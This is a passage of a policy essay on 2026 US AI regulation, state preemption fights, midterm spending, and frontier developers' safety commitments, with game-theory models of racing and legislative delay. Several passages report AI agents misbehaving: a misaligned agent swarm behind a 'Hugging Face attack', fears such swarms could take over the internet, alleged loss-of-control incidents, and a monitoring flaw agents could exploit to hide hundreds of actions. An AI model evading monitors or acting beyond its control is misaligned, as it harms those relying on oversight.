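In return for preempting some state laws, the draft would have required large developers to undergo independent audits every six months. No state had yet enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn existing minimum standards into a federal maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, argued that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would let China get ahead, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

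Opponents of preemption widened the conflict again. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia signed the letter, so some of the resistance came from the president's own party.

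On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of the June draft but limited preemption to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The bill explicitly lets states keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for people who deploy or use AI, and control over their own purchasing. That is a real concession, but the three preempted subjects make up most of the frontier safety laws states have passed and are the core of HB 286.

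Trahan's outline of 19 November would make that clause a national minimum. Less than 17 months earlier, the preemption proposals had begun with a ten-year ban and no federal safety rules. But different politicians wrote the first and last versions, and none of the proposals had become law.

### What a floor and a ceiling would do

Suppose three states have safety rules with strictness scores of 2, 5 and 8, and Congress sets a federal standard of 5. If that standard is a floor, the first state's score rises to 5 and the others stay the same. If it is a ceiling, it replaces all three state rules. The last column shows the score of the strictest rule, which a developer operating in every state would have to follow.

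| Federal law | State A | State B | State C | Average | Developer in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Average protection across the states is a misleading measure for frontier developers, which usually train one model for the whole country. By that measure, the ceiling does no harm, and it raises protection in State A. But if these developers can't follow a different safety process for each state, State C's rule already protects people in State A, so the floor adds nothing to the developers' duties, while the ceiling reduces them from 8 to 5. This explains why the dispute is mainly about ceilings. A moratorium without a federal standard, like the one the Senate rejected, would have put all three states at zero.

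Safety advocates might accept a ceiling if it were stricter than anything the states require, as a ceiling of 9 would be in this example. They would have to weigh that immediate gain against the loss of later state laws, a trade the June draft came close to offering on audits. Suppose State C's rule is still at 5, and its legislature would raise it to 8 next year. A ceiling of 5 would change nothing today, but it would prevent the increase. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are currently very similar, so advocates would mostly lose laws that nobody has passed yet.

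A floor is harder to apply than the table suggests because real laws don't have a single strictness score. Suppose federal law requires annual audits and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state law requires no audits but gives them 72 hours. A court could compare the two laws provision by provision and keep the state's stricter deadline, or compare them as a whole and perhaps override the entire state law. Trahan's outline leaves open who would judge which law is more protective, and she had not released the bill's text by late November.

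### One rulebook or many

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" on the December panel with Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of the trade association CCIA. The phrase suggests that legislators can observe the results of different laws and keep the ones that work. That benefit is limited for frontier safety because catastrophes are rare and the same companies operate in every state. States have been more useful for finding out what legislatures can pass and officials can administer, as when Illinois added audits to California's template.

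If Congress passes a weak AI law or none, states can also act without waiting for 60 senators and a president to agree. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is a fair complaint about a three-year freeze given how much the capabilities of frontier models have changed since 2023.

There is still a good argument for a national rule. A catastrophe in one state can harm people in all the others, and a state whose economy depends on AI companies may not want to impose costs on them. Strict states can also create a problem. If developers follow the strictest state law everywhere, Californian legislators may set rules for people in Utah, who cannot vote them out. A federal floor would raise standards in the laxest states but would not solve this problem.

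Schruers makes a more practical case about the burden of inconsistent laws. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Broadband Breakfast reported that his association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those numbers could reasonably alarm a small company that sells chatbots nationwide.

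The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws, which are only a few of those 131 and closely resemble one another. Their main duties also fall on large developers, which can afford lawyers. Schruers himself said that preemption is not an objective for its own sake and that what matters is a harmonised national approach. States could provide much of that without preemption, as long as they continue to copy one another.

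CCIA's estimate that preemption would save $600 billion depends mostly on its assumption about how much state laws slow AI adoption. All but about $39 billion of the total is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as CCIA assumed, and the extra revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. If preemption didn't speed up adoption at all, the total would be about $39 billion.

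Even if the estimate were correct, it would measure the benefit to the federal budget without subtracting the harms that state laws might prevent. Frontier safety laws probably account for little of that benefit, because they mostly regulate a few developers and place no direct duties on the businesses that adopt AI. They could even increase adoption if customers trust audited models more, though no one has shown that customers do.

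### What voters said in November 2026

Voters are the largest group that could enter the dispute, and by November most of them had an opinion about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the same poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

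Local ballots provide firmer evidence because voters were deciding on data centres alone. Opponents of data centres won all but two of the 41 local measures about them, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). NDTV Profit gives a slightly different count of 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Opposition extended well beyond one party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre nearby.

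Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", though they note that its shape is unclear. Even this cautious claim goes further than the polls do. In an NBC poll from October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. This is compatible with voters calling AI a major factor, because a voter can call several things a major factor but can name only one top issue. AI was not among the six choices in the exit poll question about the country's most important issue. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). Forty-four percent said they had voted partly to oppose Trump, and CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum" on him.

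When voters care about different issues, a candidate can win even if most of the voters who care about AI dislike her AI policy. Suppose 60 of 100 voters vote based on the economy and support her by 45 to 15, while the other 40 vote based on AI and reject her by 30 to 10. She wins by 55 to 45. If she then claims a mandate for her AI policy, she is counting the support of 45 people who voted based on the economy.

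Voters also had trouble sending a message about data centres with their ballots, because candidates of both parties had turned against the centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, announced a halt to data centre permits before losing to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only". Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that this was because Republicans had adopted the same position, which left little to distinguish the candidates. If that is right, it is hard to tell from the results how many votes the issue moved.

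A larger problem for safety advocates is that data centres and frontier safety are different subjects. The public joined the dispute over AI in large numbers, but mostly to argue about data centres. People who oppose a data centre may worry about electricity prices, water, jobs or the power of technology companies. Some also fear dangerous models, and CBS News found that those who think AI does more harm than good are the most opposed. But a legislator could satisfy most of these opponents by restricting construction while leaving developers' safety duties unchanged. This is the risk Schattschneider saw in widening a conflict.

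The Annenberg and Gallup surveys show clearer support for regulation in general, and a legislator can fairly cite them against doing nothing. But neither these surveys nor the exit polls settled whether a federal law should override stricter state laws.

### What the super PACs bought

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic contest in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in that contest. By NDTV Profit's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost the groups' most expensive race, even though Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one.

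Leading the Future won, but its victory mobilised safety advocates and set off the employee protest at OpenAI that lost the network Brockman's second donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. The network had wanted to make an example of a legislator who regulated AI, but doing so drew attention to its own spending. Schattschneider would have advised the stronger side to keep such a fight quiet.

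Both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future also considered primary spending more effective for making candidates known and shaping their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of a TechCrunch story. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

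The winning percentages that super PACs advertise are weak evidence of their influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated safe races from competitive ones for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the new industry groups modelled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 should be broken down the same way. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate seat in South Carolina.

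Even candidates who win may not vote as their funders hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds received over $2 million in supportive advertising while running for governor of Florida, then publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed.

The election probably influenced AI safety rules more through two state legislators it sent to the House of Representatives. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act, both won with help from Public First. They will bring their experience with state AI rules to the body that may override those rules. This resembles the change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe, except that the legislators have moved along with the issue. Two of 435 members can't pass a bill, but they can explain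 to their colleagues what a federal ceiling on state rules would remove.

### The bills after the election

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, more than the 218 needed for a majority. Trahan will then no longer need Obernolte to pass a bill in the House, and Politico reported that she may go ahead without him. Her outline appeared 16 days after the election, so the new majority is an obvious explanation for the floor.

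The election is probably not the only reason the preemption clause changed. The clause had already narrowed between June and July, after the advertisements and the letter from state lawmakers. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair the day before the outline appeared, had said on 9 November that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would make federal standards a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan may therefore have changed the clause to keep her own party's support, whatever she concluded from the election. Legislators' beliefs about the election also matter, even if they are wrong. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expects members to fear voters more than they fear the industry's money.

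The federal floor still needs four Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Trump's executive order asked Congress for a standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, so he has little reason to sign one that protects stricter state laws. Access to a few senators is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one, as the midterm spending networks understand. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that separate Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had run into disagreements by September, although that bill was then the most likely route to action in 2026.

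Lieu also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) before the session ends on 3 January. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to that attack. The bill was still in committee in late November.

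House Democrats are arguing over who will control AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. The choice of committee could affect the legislation, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, because members who deal mainly with commerce may see a frontier model differently from members who deal with national security.

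State legislatures may act before Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. On the December panel, Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature in the coming session.

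## How rivalry among developers changes their own safety policies

Congress is unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon, so frontier developers' own safety policies still matter a great deal. When a company rewrites its policy, it may drop a precaution because rivals that skip it are catching up, or adopt one because a rival's example makes the company look careless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the second process a "Race to the Top" and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the hope of starting one led to the company's founding.

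Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice partly to get hired, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its appeal. Amodei concedes that the method works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

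### When caution depends on a rival

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to delay a new model until its safeguards are ready or release it immediately. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B delays | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases at once** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If one company delays, the other gets 4 by delaying too and 3 by releasing. If one releases, the other gets 2 by releasing too and 0 by delaying. Both delaying and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes, and the companies can get stuck releasing even though both would be better off delaying. If company A thinks company B will delay with probability p, A gets an average of 4p by delaying and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, by releasing. Delaying is better for A only if p is above two-thirds, so two companies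 that would both rather be careful may race because neither trusts the other enough.

A should discount B's public promise to delay unless breaking it would hurt B. Even if B secretly plans to release, it gains by persuading A to delay, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. If B would lose 3 points by breaking the promise, perhaps because staff would resign, then B would do better to delay than to release, whatever A did. A could then rely on B and would delay too.

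Outside verification works without a penalty. If A can see B's choice before making its own, B knows that A will copy it. B then gets 4 points by delaying and 2 by releasing, so it delays. A law that fines each company 3 points for an early release also works, even if the companies don't trust each other.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a harder problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that releases while its rival delays might get 5, instead of the 3 it would get by delaying too. It would release even if it were certain that the rival would wait, so verification doesn't help when the decision is made only once. The fine of 3 still works because it reduces the 5 to 2. How much a law adds to promises and evaluators therefore depends on how much a developer gains by overtaking a cautious rival, and nobody outside the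 companies knows how much that is.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by the research group GovAI, sets out four ways to make developers stop when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. One relies on public pressure, another on an agreement among developers, a third on a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and the last on law. Developers in 2026 have tried parts of the first three. An agreement to slow down may run into legal trouble. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

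### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set required safeguards for each level of model capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A company that strictly kept this promise would sometimes delay while its rivals released models, and would get the 0 shown in the table.

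Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Although it weakens the commitment to pause, it adds disclosure through a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review.

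Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. There is a reasonable case for the new version, because if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies will still produce dangerous models. Amodei still held in November that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

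The objection is that any developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 without keeping a 2023 promise to first define the next safety level, including the tests that would warn of it. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded that promise and that its policy did define the relevant capability thresholds.

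Anthropic has also revised its scaling policy often. Version 3.4, the fifth version in under five months, came into force on 8 July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors. Many of the edits may be minor, but a rival estimating p has to consider how long the current text will last. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow a published framework and justify changes to it, but thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law. Anthropic can therefore change its scaling policy without necessarily changing the document that California enforces.

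Competition is the best explanation for the revision, since the policy refers to competitors. Open disagreement about the promise seems to have mattered little, since the appendix on competitors was still there in July despite critics' objections.

### The Defense Department and the limits that stayed

Anthropic kept a different constraint in 2026 under much more direct pressure. The US military wanted AI companies to loosen their restrictions on how it could use their models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. Such a label threatens a company's defence business and is a warning to other suppliers. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026),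 the White House was quite willing to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic despite its commitment to deregulation.

The government has a reasonable argument, since elected officials, unlike private suppliers, are accountable for how the armed forces behave. But a supplier can refuse to sell a product for purposes it considers unsafe, and the government can buy from another supplier.

OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement with the military that Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist. The employees wanted the developers to refuse together. If every leading developer refuses, the military has to accept their limits or do without the best models, but if one accepts, the others lose the business and the military gets the use it wanted.

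In this case, events were driven by a disagreement over the rule itself rather than by an incident. The disagreement didn't produce a better rule, because Anthropic's limits stayed the same and became harder to keep. But it did give outsiders evidence, beyond the promise itself, that Anthropic would accept a serious penalty before breaking its promise not to support mass surveillance. Perhaps Anthropic kept these limits and gave up the pause because the limits put one customer at risk, while the company could lose its place among the leading developers during a long pause.

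A court can decide whether the department may punish a supplier with this label, but a ruling against the department would not require the military to buy on Anthropic's terms or require OpenAI and Google to adopt those terms.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Pressure for stricter company policies grew in the summer. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them.

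The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not ask their employers to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a message quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Since OpenAI welcomed the statement and its chief scientist signed it, the statement resembles public agreement among people at rival companies more than conflict between staff and management.

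The Hugging Face attack influenced OpenAI more directly. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training and that the industry might have to pace development while society prepared for new capabilities.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, whereas they could from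 current ones.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's consent. In the table's terms, it offered to let others see its choice.

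Altman matched Anthropic's offer almost at once. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Prothom Alo reported in *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk of xAI also said he agreed. This is the best evidence in 2026 for a race to the top, because Altman explicitly promised to copy a competitor's named commitment. But OpenAI was also facing a scandal over its agents, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a promise of outside scrutiny would have appealed to OpenAI that month even if Anthropic had said nothing.

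The attack does not fully explain Amodei's position either. It may have persuaded him to slow down, but earlier in 2026 he had already called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He cited the effect of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity at the time.

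Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call to slow down, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies delay risky models without any agreement, the game in the table does not describe their situation, and they need no help to slow down. But one delay, which Meta judged for itself, is weak evidence that companies can be relied on to do this.

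### The White House accord

Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

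The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, leaving the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

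The accord also sets no limits on the pace of development, which helps explain how companies that disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. Its outside auditors assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a developer whose controls are weak by design could pass. Still, xAI and Meta committed to outside assessment, although Meta's chief executive had seen no need for a collective slowdown two weeks earlier. The September incidents and the threat of legislation probably contributed to these commitments, but so did the fact that all the main American competitors would sign together.

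### What the evaluator pledges produced

By mid-October Anthropic had kept most of its promise. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

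METR and the companies had to bargain over such terms. Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. METR had published its own proposals for access the day before Anthropic announced the arrangement. The bargaining is a modest example of disagreement improving a rule, since the evaluators wanted more freedom to publish than the developers first offered. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its review of the company's August risk report.

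OpenAI had let outside researchers test its monitoring system before Altman's pledge. METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

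On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has a team of six for four months and may publish two reports, but it can use employees' statements only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's first step.

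Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the company has retreated from Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but the published terms support their claim. OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention the September pledge. The accord calls only for an independent assessment, which the pilots can satisfy. A weak standard that everyone had signed may have let OpenAI back out of a stronger one that it had adopted to match Anthropic, just as California's narrow law gave New York a reason to trim a stronger bill.

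ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives more weight to political pressure. California sued OpenAI the same week, and Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. OpenAI is very unlikely to have negotiated four agreements in response to a lawsuit filed that week, though it may have welcomed the chance to announce them then.

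### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic's security and alignment work is not ready. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than a hundred others. It is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the next generation, except for safety research.

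In the table, no company delays while its rival continues. Yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that is a weak source for anything beyond what it quotes. Anthropic may have delayed because it values safety more than the table's numbers reflect. The delay may also set Anthropic back less than it seems to, because smaller-scale research continues and the company had released new models earlier in November. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

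Anthropic's February policy removed a promise to pause, yet nine months later the company postponed training. Its conduct became more cautious, but its written rule remained weaker, so it can end the delay at its own discretion. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the postponement. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian site Actualno, connects the essay to the coming Democratic takeover of Congress, which gave Anthropic a reason to show legislators what a workable rule might look like. Anthropic had also just gone public, and its shares rose 5% on the day. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because the essay also described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

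Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to let an agency stop the training or use of a model that doesn't meet the safety standard for its capabilities. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that such rules would favor incumbents with many lawyers, and that Amodei had not considered how to control the regulator. The first objection is weaker, because the proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier.

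Relaying a Reuters comparison, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. The table would lead one to expect this difference, because a company that waits alone loses ground every day, while a law would hold back its American competitors equally. Such a law would not hold back Chinese developers, whom Amodei wants to restrain with export controls.

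## How conflict delays or weakens a rule

Amodei's proposals need an act of Congress. Opponents don't have to defeat such an act in a vote, because they get what they want as long as it doesn't pass. If they help draft it, they can make it hard to enforce. Colorado's AI Act and the European Union's both met this kind of opposition. Companies will have to obey large parts of the two laws later than legislators planned, or not at all.

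### Waiting for the other side to concede

In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses for as long as they fight, and the one that holds out longer wins. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, used this idea to explain why countries put up with ruinous inflation for years even when everyone agrees that the government must close its deficit. The parties disagree about who should pay. After the First World War, the right in France, Germany and Italy wanted indirect taxes and proportional income taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes. Each side waited for the other to accept the larger share of the tax burden.

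Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets out the simplest version of the model. Suppose a trade association and a safety group both want a federal AI law, but each wants its own text. Each loses 1 unit for every month without a law and gains 12 units if its own text passes instead of its rival's. Holding out for another month makes sense only if the expected gain is at least 1. If the rival concedes at a rate of 1/12 a month, the expected gain is 12 × 1/12 = 1, so each side is indifferent between conceding now and waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side therefore concedes at a rate equal to its monthly loss from waiting divided by its gain from winning.

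When each side concedes at a rate of 1/12 a month, the combined rate is 1/6, and the dispute lasts six months on average. The chance that it lasts more than a year is e⁻², or about 14%. Each side expects to lose 6 units by waiting and has an even chance of winning 12, so on average neither side gains anything and their combined losses from waiting equal the value of the prize.

In their 1989 working paper, Alesina and Drazen add private information by assuming that each group knows how much it suffers from the delay but not how much its rival does. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would concede at once, because it could not expect to outlast the other. As time passes with no concession, each side learns that its rival is tougher than it had hoped, until one gives up.

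They also find that the more unequally the winner and loser will share the burden, the longer the delay. If the two sides will share it equally, they settle immediately. A dispute may also finally end on terms that somebody rejected earlier. Raymond Poincaré's successful programme for France in 1926 closely resembled the one he had proposed in 1924. A long conflict over a law can therefore delay it for years without improving its content.

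The historical evidence broadly supports the model. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that, in a large sample of countries, reforms were more likely during crises, under new governments, when one party was firmly in control, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. The United States in 2027, with a Democratic House and a Republican president, will have few of those advantages.

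The model is much worse at predicting when a particular dispute will end. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that when both sides have private information, the model generally has a continuum of equilibria. Levin also points out an odd result when the sides value winning differently. If winning is worth 5 to one side and 10 to the other, and both lose the same amount by waiting, the side that cares less wins two-thirds of the time. Each side has to concede at a rate that keeps its rival indifferent between waiting and conceding, so that rate depends on what the rival would gain by winning.

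### When one side prefers to have no rule

Everyone suffers from high inflation, but a company that opposes an AI law may be better off without one. Suppose the company spends 1 unit a month lobbying against the law and saves 3 units a month in audits and paperwork while there is no law. It then gains 2 units a month by waiting (a cost of −2), so it never has to concede, however long the safety group holds out.

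A side can win the contest merely because the other suspects it will never concede. Levin analyzes what happens when each side might refuse to concede. If the costs and gains stay the same, but there is a 20% chance that the industry will never concede and a 5% chance that the safety group never will, the safety group concedes at the start with a probability of 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Companies therefore benefit from looking content with no law, whether or not they are.

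Companies sometimes want a law because they fear that waiting could leave them with a dozen different state laws, distrustful customers, or a much harsher law after a disaster. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed the first of these risks, so companies could have held out against a federal law for a decade with little harm to themselves.

Once a legislature has passed a law with a fixed start date, its supporters can wait for it to take effect, while its opponents have to get it changed before then. This gives the supporters an advantage, although the date is easy to move.

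### How far AI moves during a dispute

AI systems change while people argue about the laws meant to govern them. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a slower pace, with the length doubling roughly every four months. The table shows how many times longer those tasks would become during a dispute if each trend continued.

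| Length of dispute | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| One year | 8 times | 17 times |
| Two years | 64 times | about 295 times |

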